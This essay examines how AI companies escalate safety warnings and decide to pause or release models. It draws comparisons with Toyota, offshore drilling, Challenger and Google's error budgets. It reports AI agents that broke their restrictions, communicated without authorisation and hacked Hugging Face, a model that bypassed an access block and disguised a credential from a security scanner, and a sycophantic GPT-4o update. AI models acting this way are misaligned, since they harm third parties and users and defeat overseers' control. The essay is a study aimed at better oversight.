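Stopping work on 27 June would have ended that evaluation run two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI could have restarted it a few days later, as it did in July, and the agents might have found another way out. The July restart is the best evidence that a pause alone was not enough. To prevent the attack, OpenAI would have had to use the pause to learn what the agents were doing and then change either the model or its surroundings.

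The May warning was probably the most valuable. OpenAI reports that the agents that rebuilt the board on 8 July were trained while the original board was in use. It also found that the more serious kind of unauthorised communication rose sharply over one of the training runs behind the main model. If the team's observation had reached someone able to interrupt training in May, the company might have stopped the model learning the behaviour, rather than containing it afterwards.

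OpenAI wrote in its technical report of 26 August that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which OpenAI published the same day, says "should have". OpenAI accepted more blame in this second version, and added that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed to the incident. It was still reviewing how staff had handled those warnings. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, published a separate investigation that day, but it dealt with the models' behaviour.

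### OpenAI's 30-minute pause rule

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a time limit for reviewing its most serious alerts. When the monitoring system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If those teams "cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive", OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

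The new rule mainly changes the default. On 27 June the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Now a run stops unless staff can show that the alert is a false alarm, so it pauses if they are unsure. This matters most at night or during a busy shift, when responders are least likely to reach a firm conclusion in half an hour.

The rule might not have stopped the June run. OpenAI attached it to a system that reads the agents' reasoning and actions, while the June alert came from a network security tool. Someone would also have had to classify the port sweep as a likely violation of a critical boundary. If they had, the rule should have led to a pause, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real. The responders could have justified continuing only by arguing that real hacking in a hacking test counts as a false alarm. OpenAI should explicitly exclude that reading.

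OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This was a test in hindsight, on an incident the company had already studied closely and used to improve its monitors, but it at least suggests that a 30-minute limit would have been short enough. A separate target allows 30 minutes for sending an alert once the system detects something concerning, so up to an hour could pass before a pause. In the July attack, the agents took just under 13 hours to get from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to controlling several clusters. An hour's delay would have been tolerable then, but faster agents could do a lot of damage in that time.

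OpenAI pages three teams without saying whose view prevails if they disagree, and one of them is the research team, whose work the pause would interrupt. The rule's wording, "expected to pause", is also weaker than an automatic stop. OpenAI plans to define who decides whether to pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart. It is also working on software that ends an evaluation if nobody answers the page, and it eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without a human decision.

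The 30-minute clock starts with an alert from the monitoring system, but in May it was a team of employees who saw the agents breaking their restrictions. OpenAI has promised a procedure for escalating problems detected by employees as well as by software, but it has not said that an employee's report will start the same clock.

### The andon cord at Toyota

Toyota has used a similar rule in its car factories for decades. Any worker who notices a problem can pull the andon cord, which runs along the assembly line. Jeffrey Liker, an engineer who studied the company for many years, explains the procedure in *The Toyota Way* (2004). Pulling the cord turns on a yellow light and calls the team leader, but the line keeps moving. The team leader has until the car reaches the next workstation, often less than a minute, to solve the problem. If the problem isn't solved by then, the light turns red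 and that section of the line stops automatically.

As with OpenAI's rule, work at Toyota stops if nobody resolves the problem in time. Toyota's version is stronger because the worker who sees the problem starts the countdown, and because the line then stops unless a team leader cancels the stop, so nobody needs the courage to order it.

Kazuhiro Mishina (1992), in the Harvard Business School case study *Toyota Motor Manufacturing, U.S.A., Inc.*, reported that a worker at Toyota's plant in Kentucky pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift on average, and that one of those pulls typically stopped the line. Most pulls were therefore requests for help that didn't stop production, which is probably a large part of why workers made so many.

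Managers' reactions matter as well. Liker describes an American manager at the Kentucky plant who was proud that his engine department had gone a month without stopping the assembly line. Fujio Cho, the plant's Japanese president, told him that every factory has problems, so he must be hiding his. Most companies would have praised him. An AI company whose responders never pause anything could ask whether they are hiding problems, though its agents might also be well behaved.

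Even Toyota made exceptions when stopping the line became expensive. In Mishina's case study of defective car seats at the Kentucky plant, replacements had to come from a supplier, which took much longer than a team leader's quick repair. Managers therefore let the cars continue down the line and dealt with the seats later, and cars with unresolved seat problems piled up outside. The exception was practical, but it also removed the pressure to find out why the seats were defective. Similarly, OpenAI restarted work on 7 July before anyone had dealt with the underlying cause.

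The comparison has limits. An assembly worker can see a badly fitted part, and the team has met most problems before. Responders at an AI company may have to read hours of an agent's work to find out whether anything is wrong. Critical alerts are also much rarer than assembly faults, so responders get little practice at stopping work.

### Stop-work authority in the oil industry

The oil industry gives its workers a broader right, called stop-work authority. Anyone who believes a job is dangerous may stop it, whatever their rank. In the United States, a federal rule issued in 2013 requires offshore operators to let everyone on site stop work without fear of reprisal when there is an imminent risk. Others must comply immediately. Work may resume only after the person with ultimate authority on the facility determines that the danger is over.

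A written right to stop work does not guarantee that people will use it. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had the authority to stop a job before the explosion in April 2010 that killed 11 of them and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. *Deep Water* (2011), the national commission's report on the disaster, describes a survey of the crew taken a few weeks before the explosion. About 46% of respondents felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The same survey found safety management on the rig relatively strong in many respects, so a good deal of fear can exist even under a fairly good safety programme.

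On the day of the explosion, misjudgment was probably a bigger problem than fear. Hours beforehand, the crew and BP's supervisors ran a pressure test to check that the well was sealed. The readings were abnormal, but the men settled on an innocent explanation and concluded that the well had passed. People don't use their authority to stop dangerous work if they think it is safe. The on-call staff at OpenAI may have made a similar error on 27 June, when they saw a real anomaly and had a ready explanation for it.

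Other evidence suggests that workers often stay silent. Ragain and colleagues (2011) surveyed workers in several industries for *A Study of Safety Intervention*. The workers reported stepping in on only about two in five of the unsafe acts they saw, and a common reason for staying silent was that they expected the other person to become defensive or angry. Ragain and colleagues sell training in how to intervene, so they benefit from a low figure, but people describing their own conduct are more likely to overstate than understate how often they speak up. *"We can stop work, but then nothing gets done"* (Weber, MacGregor, Provan and Rae, 2018) examines what helps and hinders workers in stopping a job, and its title gives another reason for their reluctance.

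None of this research measures how many accidents stop-work authority prevents. Companies that adopt it usually change other safety practices at the same time, and nobody can count the accidents that a timely stop averted. There is better evidence that announcing the authority achieves little if workers expect trouble for using it or can't recognise when to use it. Toyota's cord avoids much of these problems because pulling it is routine, help arrives within seconds and the stop is automatic.

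### The cost of needless stops

Every rule that favours stopping will sometimes stop harmless work. Whether that is worth it depends on how the cost of a pause compares with the damage it might prevent. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is real, *C* the cost of pausing and *L* the loss that the pause would prevent if the alert is real. Pausing is worthwhile when the expected loss exceeds the cost:

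*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / *L*

Suppose, using invented figures, that pausing an evaluation for a day costs $100,000 and a break-in at another company would cost $50 million. The company should then pause whenever the chance of a real problem is above 0.2%, so a responder who is 99% sure that the alert is harmless should still stop the run. If pausing a popular product cost $20 million a day, the threshold would be 40%.

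A strict rule therefore suits internal tests better than public products, because people can usually rerun an evaluation and no customers depend on it. A pause is worth less if the company resumes work without understanding the problem, because the pause then prevents only part of the loss, which makes *L* in the formula smaller.

The total running time lost depends on how many alerts responders can clear in time. In another invented example, a company gets 20 critical alerts a month. Responders need the full 30 minutes to clear 16 of them as false alarms, and the other 4 take a further six hours each. Under a rule like OpenAI's, only those 4 runs stop, and they lose 24 hours in total. If the company instead paused every run as soon as the alert arrived, it would lose an extra half-hour for each of the 20 alerts, bringing the total to 34 hours. For tests of hacking ability, losing those 10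 extra hours a month looks worthwhile, because the agents couldn't do further damage while people read the logs.

The scope of a stop matters even more than its length. If the company has 100 runs going around the clock, it has about 72,000 hours of work a month, and losing 34 of them is trivial. But if responders can only shut down the whole research cluster, one six-hour stop loses 600 hours. Toyota limits such losses by dividing its lines into sections with a few spare cars between them, so one section can stop for several minutes before the next runs out of work. The tools OpenAI is building to halt particular agents or tests serve the same purpose. They should also make responders more willing to act, since stopping one run is a much easier decision than stopping them all.

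Researchers who keep losing work to false alarms will also press managers to raise the threshold for stopping work or grant exceptions, and responders may become reluctant to pause anything. Reducing false alarms therefore helps protect the stopping rule, provided the company doesn't do it by ignoring ambiguous cases.

OpenAI's experience suggests that a late stop can be far more disruptive than an early one. On 27 June, responders could have paused one evaluation run. In late July, the company had to rebuild a research cluster, shut down a family of models and stop all training of the main one. A wider pause in training followed in August. OpenAI described the response as involving "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Even many needless pauses of single runs would have been less disruptive, although nobody could have known in June which alert would matter.

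### Pausing a long-running model in time

On 20 July, the day OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, it also published an account of a warning that had led it to pause employees' access to a long-running model (see the first section). The details help explain why this warning led to a stop and the warnings about the message board did not.

In one case, an employee had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, with instructions to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The contest's rules called for results to be submitted on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's rules, bypassed the restriction that blocked outside access and published its entry. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it and used its method. In another case,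 the model disguised a login credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it, and told the user it was doing so.

Both cases were much easier to interpret than a port sweep in a hacking test. The model visibly broke clear instructions or restrictions, and in the GitHub case outsiders could see the result. OpenAI was also watching this model specifically to find out whether it was safe to use more widely, so the trial was meant to produce reports of bad behaviour. In ExploitGym, staff wanted to know how well the agents could hack, so signs of hacking looked like progress.

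To test the safeguards it built during the pause, OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved before. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. It reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed. OpenAI studied the behaviour before restarting in this case, whereas in the 7 July case it repaired the software that the agents had exploited.

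OpenAI's new monitor can automatically pause a session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. As with the andon cord, work stops quickly and a person nearby can clear the alarm. But the user is usually the person who most wants the task finished. The user's approval is enough for minor alarms, but somebody else should approve the restart after a serious one. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt users less often.

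The newsletter thezvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, praised OpenAI for "actually taking the model offline for a time to build new safeguards", but saw in the company's account "a failure to realize the gravity of the situation". The praise seems deserved, but the account is of limited use as a model for others because OpenAI gives no dates for the failures or the pause and doesn't say who ordered the pause. Readers can't tell whether the decision came from a clear procedure or the right person happened to be paying attention.

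### Chats flagged before a shooting

Escalation can also fail when the warning concerns a user. In *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (February 2026), the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's automated review had flagged a user's ChatGPT conversations in June 2025 because they described gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to tell the Canadian police. The leaders decided not to, but OpenAI banned the account. In February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

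In this case, staff did pass the warning upward. OpenAI's rule for contacting the police required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm, and the company said the conversations had not met that standard. It had no agreed course of action for a case that alarmed experienced reviewers but fell short of the threshold. Banning the account protected OpenAI's service but did not alert anyone who could investigate the danger. Nobody can know whether a call to the police would have prevented the killings, and reporting every violent conversation would expose many harmless people to investigation. After the shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had changed its criteria and would have referred the account to the police under the new ones.

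## How much evidence it takes to hold back a launch

A warning about a model can fail the same way the warning about the Tumbler Ridge user did. People with the power to act hear the concern, but the evidence does not meet the standard they apply.

That standard depends largely on the default, which is what happens when the evidence is unclear. A company can launch a model unless someone shows that it is harmful, or hold it back unless someone shows that it is safe. The choice between these defaults makes no difference when the evidence is strong:

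| State of the evidence | Launch unless harm is shown | Hold unless safety is shown |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm is very likely | Hold | Hold |
| Nobody can tell | Launch | Hold |
| Serious harm is very unlikely | Launch | Launch |

Suppose reviewers at two companies agree that an update has a 30% chance of a serious flaw. The companies will still make opposite decisions if one must be 90% sure of harm before it holds back an update and the other must be 95% sure of safety before it launches. The first will launch, and the second will wait until further tests bring the chance of a flaw below 5%.

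Neither holding nor launching by default suits every release. As with pausing a run, the choice depends on how the downsides of delay compare with the harm the release could cause. Holding by default would make sense for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, but not for a spelling correction on a help page. A company can also use different defaults for different risks, as OpenAI did in the spring of 2025.

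### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model when OpenAI launched an update to it in 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published a week later, explains how the update made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, agreed with them too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

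The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launching the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It then ran A/B tests, which give the new version to a small group of users and compare their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who got the update seemed to like it. OpenAI also had safety evaluations that could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. It used its tests for hallucination (making things up) and deception more to track progress than to stop a release. None of its launch tests measured sycophancy,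 although its published rules for model behaviour prohibited it.

The last evidence came from experienced model designers, who talk to each new model at length in what OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some of them said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI says it then had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users in the A/B tests had responded well. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had convinced the company that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later described the launch as "the wrong call".

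Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that the winning version of ChatGPT, known internally as HH, stood out in A/B tests partly because users were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

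According to OpenAI's account, by contrast, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both versions could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. Whether anyone named the problem matters because engineers can test for a specific problem but can do little with a feeling that something is off.

If staff had named the problem, OpenAI could have delayed the update long enough to measure sycophancy, which would have been better than either launching or withholding it. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and a rough check would probably have taken days rather than months. If OpenAI's default had been to hold an update until it was shown to be safe, the testers' unease would have led to such a check automatically.

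Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March version OpenAI restored was among "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman had called too sycophantic. OpenAI wanted to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. It seems to have required less evidence of safety for a model already in use than it now wished it had required for the new one.

### Why satisfied users outweighed the experts

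OpenAI's leaders had some reason to doubt the testers, because people who pay close attention to a model's tone will sometimes dislike a harmless change. The company has not published how often the testers' earlier concerns proved wrong.

Much depends on what decision-makers think an A/B test measures, as an invented example shows. Out of every 100 updates, 10 have a serious flaw. Testers feel uneasy about 7 of those 10 and 18 of the 90 good ones, so an update that makes them uneasy has a 7 in 25, or 28%, chance of being flawed.

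Users then respond well to the update in an A/B test. Suppose 90% of good updates please users but only 20% of flawed ones do. Of the 25 updates that worried the testers, about 16 good ones and 1.4 flawed ones would also please users, so the chance of a flaw drops from 28% to about 8%. But if users like flawed updates just as often as good ones, the A/B test provides no information about the flaw, and the chance stays at 28%.

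Users like sycophancy even though it is a flaw. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Participants rated sycophantic answers as better, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. High ratings were therefore no evidence against sycophancy and may even have been caused by it. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up ratings both to train the update and to judge it in the A/B tests, so the good result partly confirmed that training had made users more likely to give a thumbs-up.

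A/B tests are also much better at detecting common reactions than rare harm. After the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose an update raised that share by half, to 0.105%. In a test with 10,000 users on each version, the company would expect 7 users with these signs on the old version and 10 or 11 on the new one, a gap that chance could easily produce. It would need roughly 112,000 users on each version for an 80% chance of detecting the increase by the usual statistical standard. It would need only about 8,000 on each for the same chance of detecting a rise in satisfaction from 70% to 72%.

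Among the 800 million people using ChatGPT each week by late 2025, that undetected increase would mean 280,000 more showing signs of a crisis. The size of the increase is invented, and nobody has measured what the April update did to users' mental health. OpenAI could not have found such an effect in April, however large its test, because it was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

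The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a comment on OpenAI's post, that the company's biggest mistake was giving automated evaluations and A/B tests more weight than testers' vibe checks. That seems right for this launch, but OpenAI could hardly let every uneasy tester veto an update. It would make more sense to delay the update long enough to test their concerns.

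### Which promises OpenAI kept

OpenAI promised to formally approve a model's behaviour before each launch and to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block one. It committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try models early, give more weight to expert testers, and explain known limitations with each update.

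In July 2025, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* pointed out that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them. The company had not said who approved the April update or what test results it required for a launch.

Some changes became visible later. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI sped up its work on sycophancy tests, and GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford University found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced that OpenAI was testing a system that switches sensitive conversations to models designed to handle them with more care (quoted in Willison, 2025). The 0.07% estimate also shows that the company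 had begun counting a kind of harm it had previously overlooked.

These changes probably made ChatGPT safer, but they don't show what OpenAI now does when testers and user metrics disagree. Outsiders can hardly check the promise to block launches, because companies rarely announce updates they decide not to release. The closest public example is OpenAI's pause of its long-running model in 2026, but that model's misbehaviour was obvious, so the pause doesn't show whether unease alone would be enough to block a launch.

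User numbers remained important. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a forum post, notes that OpenAI had bought Statsig, a company that runs A/B tests, the month before. A tester with doubts about a popular update would therefore still be arguing against the kind of number that helped HH win, though none of this proves that OpenAI broke its promise.

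### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) traced the loss to a joint in the right booster rocket, where the seals meant to keep hot gas inside had failed.

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against the launch the evening before. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C), and the boosters' seals, called O-rings, had never flown below 53°F (12°C). Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, thought cold O-rings would harden and seal the joint too slowly. In a conference call with NASA, Thiokol recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F.

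Participants asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he couldn't. He had inspected the boosters after the coldest flight and seen jet-black grease where gas had leaked past a seal, but he had no measurements from which to estimate a probability of failure. Someone objected that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. George Hardy, a NASA engineering manager, said he was appalled by the contractor's recommendation not to launch, but would not go against it.

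Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes to talk in private and took about thirty. Jerald Mason, the most senior of them, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers came back on the line and recommended launching, though no engineer had spoken in favour of it.

Normally Thiokol had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready. Lund told the Commission that this time his team had instead looked for proof that the booster would fail, and "couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". He hadn't noticed the change at the time. The engineers were right that the danger was too great, but the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that they could never have proved that the booster would fail. Five of the seals held during the launch, so a prediction that they would all fail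 would have been wrong.

The burden of proof also shifted the next morning, in a separate discussion about ice on the launch pad. Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure that the flight was safe because of the ice. That statement would be enough to stop a launch that required proof of safety, but NASA's managers took it as a caution and went ahead. The Commission concluded that NASA seemed to be asking the contractor to prove that launching was unsafe. This finding concerns only the ice, which did not cause the accident, but it closely matches what Lund and Boisjoly described about the O-rings.

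Challenger was also a failure of escalation, because the officials with the final say never heard about the argument over the O-rings. Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that NASA would not have launched below 53°F if they had known about it. Those officials might therefore have applied the normal standard, in which case the reversed burden of proof led to the launch only because the dispute stayed at a lower level.

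### Vaughan's disagreement with the simple story

After the accident, many people believed that NASA's managers had known the danger and broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the case as an example of such misconduct but changed her mind about halfway through a year's work, according to Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*.

The Commission criticised Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, for waiving a launch restriction before six consecutive flights. Vaughan found that a waiver was a formal NASA procedure, which the Commission had mistaken for reckless disregard of requirements, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Vaughan (1998) argues in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* that the managers broke no rules in deciding to launch.

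In Vaughan's account, the standard of safety slipped over several years. When a shuttle came back with damaged O-rings, engineers and managers investigated, found a cause that seemed peculiar to that flight and classified the risk as acceptable. They then judged the next case of damage against what they had already accepted. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. Cost and schedule pressure mattered a great deal, but mainly by influencing what everyone, including the engineers, considered reasonable.

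NASA had a strong tradition of requiring numbers from people who wanted to show that a launch was safe, and this had served it well. On the eve of the Challenger launch, it also required numbers from people who wanted to stop the launch. Vaughan thinks the observations and intuition of the engineers closest to the boosters should have been enough for a delay in such unfamiliar conditions.

She also shows that the engineers could have produced numbers. After the accident, two investigators charted temperature against O-ring damage for every previous flight and found a clear link. Thiokol's engineers had access to the same data, but nobody thought to draw that chart during a rushed evening. With another day, they might have produced the evidence NASA was demanding.

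Vaughan's case about the rules is persuasive because she worked from a huge archive of NASA's own documents. It doesn't refute the Commission's conclusion that Thiokol's managers gave way to please a major customer, since they could have done that without breaking any rule. But her account is more worrying than the Commission's for anyone designing release rules, because punishing people who break the rules won't help if everybody follows them and the rules require objectors to prove harm.

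### Google's error budget

One remedy is to agree on the evidence for a halt before anyone knows which launch it will affect. Google does this for ordinary software failures with an error budget. The staff who keep a service running and the developers who add features to it agree on a target, such as answering 99.9% of requests successfully. The budget is the number of failures that the target leaves room for. For a service with 10 million requests in four weeks:

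(1 − 0.999) × 10,000,000 = 10,000 failures

Suppose ordinary faults use up 5,000 of these failures, and a bad release causes another 4,000. The developers have 1,000 left. If their next release causes 1,500 failures, the total is 10,500 and feature releases stop.

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) keeps releases halted until the service is back within its target for the preceding four weeks. In the example, releases could therefore resume once enough of the failures were more than four weeks old. Any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a written investigation and at least one top-priority repair. The bad release with 4,000 failures would require both, even though it did not exhaust the budget.

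Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that developers become more careful as the error budget shrinks, because they don't want to lose their next launch. The company's monitoring system, rather than the developers or the reliability team, counts the failures. That count determines whether a release is held back, so nobody has to persuade a manager that the release is risky. Google adds that this works only if the reliability team has the authority to stop launches.

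Thurgood's policy lets urgent repairs and security fixes continue during a halt. If the teams disagree about the count or about what the policy requires, the chief technology officer decides. *Good housekeeping for error budgets* (Hilton, Warner and Bramley, 2018) describes another exception, the "silver bullet", which lets product managers release a critical feature during a halt, for example before a major conference. It recommends making silver bullets rare and hard to use, and says the company should treat each use as a failure and investigate how it came about.

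The advantage of giving the exception to the people who most want to launch is that they have to use it openly and explain themselves afterwards, whereas a manager who quietly persuades the reliability team to look away leaves no record. All these descriptions come from Google's staff, who don't report how often the company halts releases or how often product managers override a halt. Hilton and colleagues call a freeze a last resort and concede that a month-long one may be unacceptable in practice. They have also seen failures accumulate after a freeze, when all the delayed changes reach users at once.

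### AI harms that are rare or disputed

Google matches its response to the severity of the failure. In its example of an app for managing contacts, engineers should quickly fix a fault that stops some profile pictures from loading. If the app shows one user's private contacts to another, taking the whole service down would be appropriate. An error budget makes sense for missing pictures, but no company should set one that permits leaks of private contacts.

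AI companies could use budgets for common, fairly minor faults, such as refusing harmless requests. Counts of rare harms are too small to be reliable, and a limit on them takes effect only after the incidents have happened. Suppose a company expects two serious incidents a month and halts releases if it gets more than three. Even if the model doesn't change, chance alone will push the count over the limit in about one month in seven. If an update doubles the true rate to four a month, the count will still be within the limit 43% of the time.

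People also disagree about what counts as a failure. It is clear whether a server answered a request, but one reviewer may see encouragement in a chatbot's reply where another sees flattery. When a user has a mental health crisis after long conversations with a chatbot, it is hard to tell how much the chatbot contributed. A company that counts such cases has to write a definition and train a classifier to apply it, and small changes to either could halve the count.

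Limits are easier to set on tests that a company runs before launch. For instance, the company might present a model with 1,000 plainly bad plans and refuse to launch if the model endorses more than 50. The test measures only a proxy for the harm, but the count is large enough to be reliable and no user gets hurt. OpenAI's promise to block launches on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" allows for such a limit.

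A company can also write a rule for concerns that no one has measured yet. For example, if two of its five expert testers independently report the same concern, the launch waits up to two weeks while engineers build a test for it. If they can't build one in time, a senior person who didn't work on the update decides whether to launch, and must give written reasons for going ahead. This rule would have covered both the GPT-4o update and the O-ring concerns before the Challenger launch, provided the testers or engineers had been specific enough. Its main drawback is that some harmless updates would arrive up to two weeks late.

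### How written thresholds give way

A team that has used up its error budget can improve its service or lower its target. If it lowers the target from 99.9% to 99.8%, its budget for 10 million requests doubles to 20,000 failures, and a service with 10,500 is well within it. Google allows teams to loosen a target so that they can launch more. That can be reasonable if users don't notice the failures, but a team that does it during a launch halt is cancelling the halt.

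People can also keep a threshold but change what counts towards it. NASA required its project teams to log every flight anomaly and send it up for review. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, told the Commission that the booster project did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly. The damage therefore never appeared in the system meant to flag it. Nobody may have intended to hide anything, since by Vaughan's account the engineers sincerely regarded the erosion as normal.

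Repeated exceptions have a similar effect. After NASA waived its launch restriction six times in a row, the restriction no longer held back launches, and the Commission found that no system required all levels of management to consider such waivers. A company could limit this by giving every exception an expiry date and requiring a more senior person to approve each renewal.

AI companies revise their written thresholds too. OpenAI published a new version of its frontier safety framework on 15 April 2025, ten days before it finished rolling out the GPT-4o update. According to Georgetown Law, OpenAI removed mass manipulation from the risks it assesses before deployment and said it would consider releasing "high risk" models. There is no evidence that this affected the decision on GPT-4o. Companies have good reasons to revise such documents as they learn more, but when they do so during a busy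 period of launches, outsiders can't easily tell whether they are correcting a mistake or giving in to pressure to release.

A company that changes its thresholds only at planned reviews can't lower one to let a particular model through. Thurgood's policy sets a review date about a year later and names its author, reviewer and approver.

A ban on all changes between reviews would go too far, though. The night before the Challenger launch, Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion at the last minute, after 24 successful flights under the existing criteria. His objection was reasonable as a general point about fairness, but the existing criteria set no minimum temperature for the joint, so keeping to them meant ignoring the new danger. Companies should therefore be able to tighten a threshold at any time, even the night before a launch, but should have to wait for the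 next review to loosen one.

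## Who can block a release

A company can agree in advance on what evidence should hold back a launch, but a person or committee still has to apply the rule when the launch date is close. They may have the right to stop the release or only to object to it. Companies tend to call both "oversight", a term that doesn't distinguish between four separate powers.

An adviser can recommend against a release, but the decision-maker can go ahead anyway. Someone with the power to delay can hold a release for a while, for instance until testers have answered a question. A veto blocks the release until its holder lifts it. Someone with the power to reverse a launch can withdraw a model that people already use, as OpenAI's leaders did with the GPT-4o update in April 2025.

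These powers can be stronger or weaker in practice than they are formally. A committee that can request more data as often as it likes has something close to a veto, because the company can't wait forever. A veto is much weaker if the company can release a model to users as a "test" and ask for approval later. For deployment monitoring, the power to reverse a launch matters most, since the evidence usually arrives after the launch. A committee that only approves new releases may never look at that evidence unless someone puts the released model back on its agenda.

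### Formal and real authority

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explained in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) why the person with the right to decide often doesn't control the decision. They call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over it real authority. Real authority depends on information. A boss who can't tell a good project from a disastrous one will often do best to accept a well-informed subordinate's recommendation, as long as the two want roughly the same things. The subordinate then has real authority over the decision.

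In a simplified version of their model, *E* is the chance that the boss finds out which project is best, and *e* is the chance that the subordinate does. The boss chooses whenever she is informed. If she is not, she approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, so the subordinate has real authority with probability:

(1 − *E*) × *e*

Suppose a busy boss is informed 10% of the time and her subordinate 90% of the time. In 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases, only the subordinate is informed and so controls the decision, although the boss has formal authority over every decision. In another 9% of cases neither of them knows enough, and in this model of authority nothing goes ahead. An AI company with a finished system and a launch date may well release it anyway.

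The model matters most for a safety committee when executives want to launch and the committee would object if it had all the facts. Across ten such releases, a committee that discovers the problem by itself only once would block one release and approve nine. With the same legal powers, but with its own staff and the ability to search the monitoring data, it might discover six of the problems and block six releases.

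Aghion and Tirole also found that subordinates under close supervision put less effort into finding good projects, because they expect to be overruled. Safety staff at an AI company might likewise test less carefully if they expected a committee to repeat their work. A committee therefore has good reason to examine a few important releases closely and leave minor updates alone.

### OpenAI's executives and advisers

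OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out most of the company's release procedure. It is OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the published policy on which capabilities require safeguards or a halt. A group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and safeguards and recommends whether to deploy a model. The chief executive or their designee makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. Company leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, usually for a year at a time. OpenAI specifies that the group cannot "filibuster", so leadership can decide without it.

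The Safety Advisory Group can only advise. OpenAI documents the group's reasoning and lets employees ask for a summary of its recommendations, so overruling the group leaves a record, but people outside the company would probably not find out.

The group relies on others for its evidence. The *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the team's work did move to several other teams, the group might find it harder to get one complete assessment of a model.

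### The committee above OpenAI's executives

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member when OpenAI created it in May 2024, so he helped to oversee his own decisions. He left that September, when OpenAI made the committee independent and gave it authority to delay launches. Jay Peters reported in The Verge that Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Company leadership would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models.

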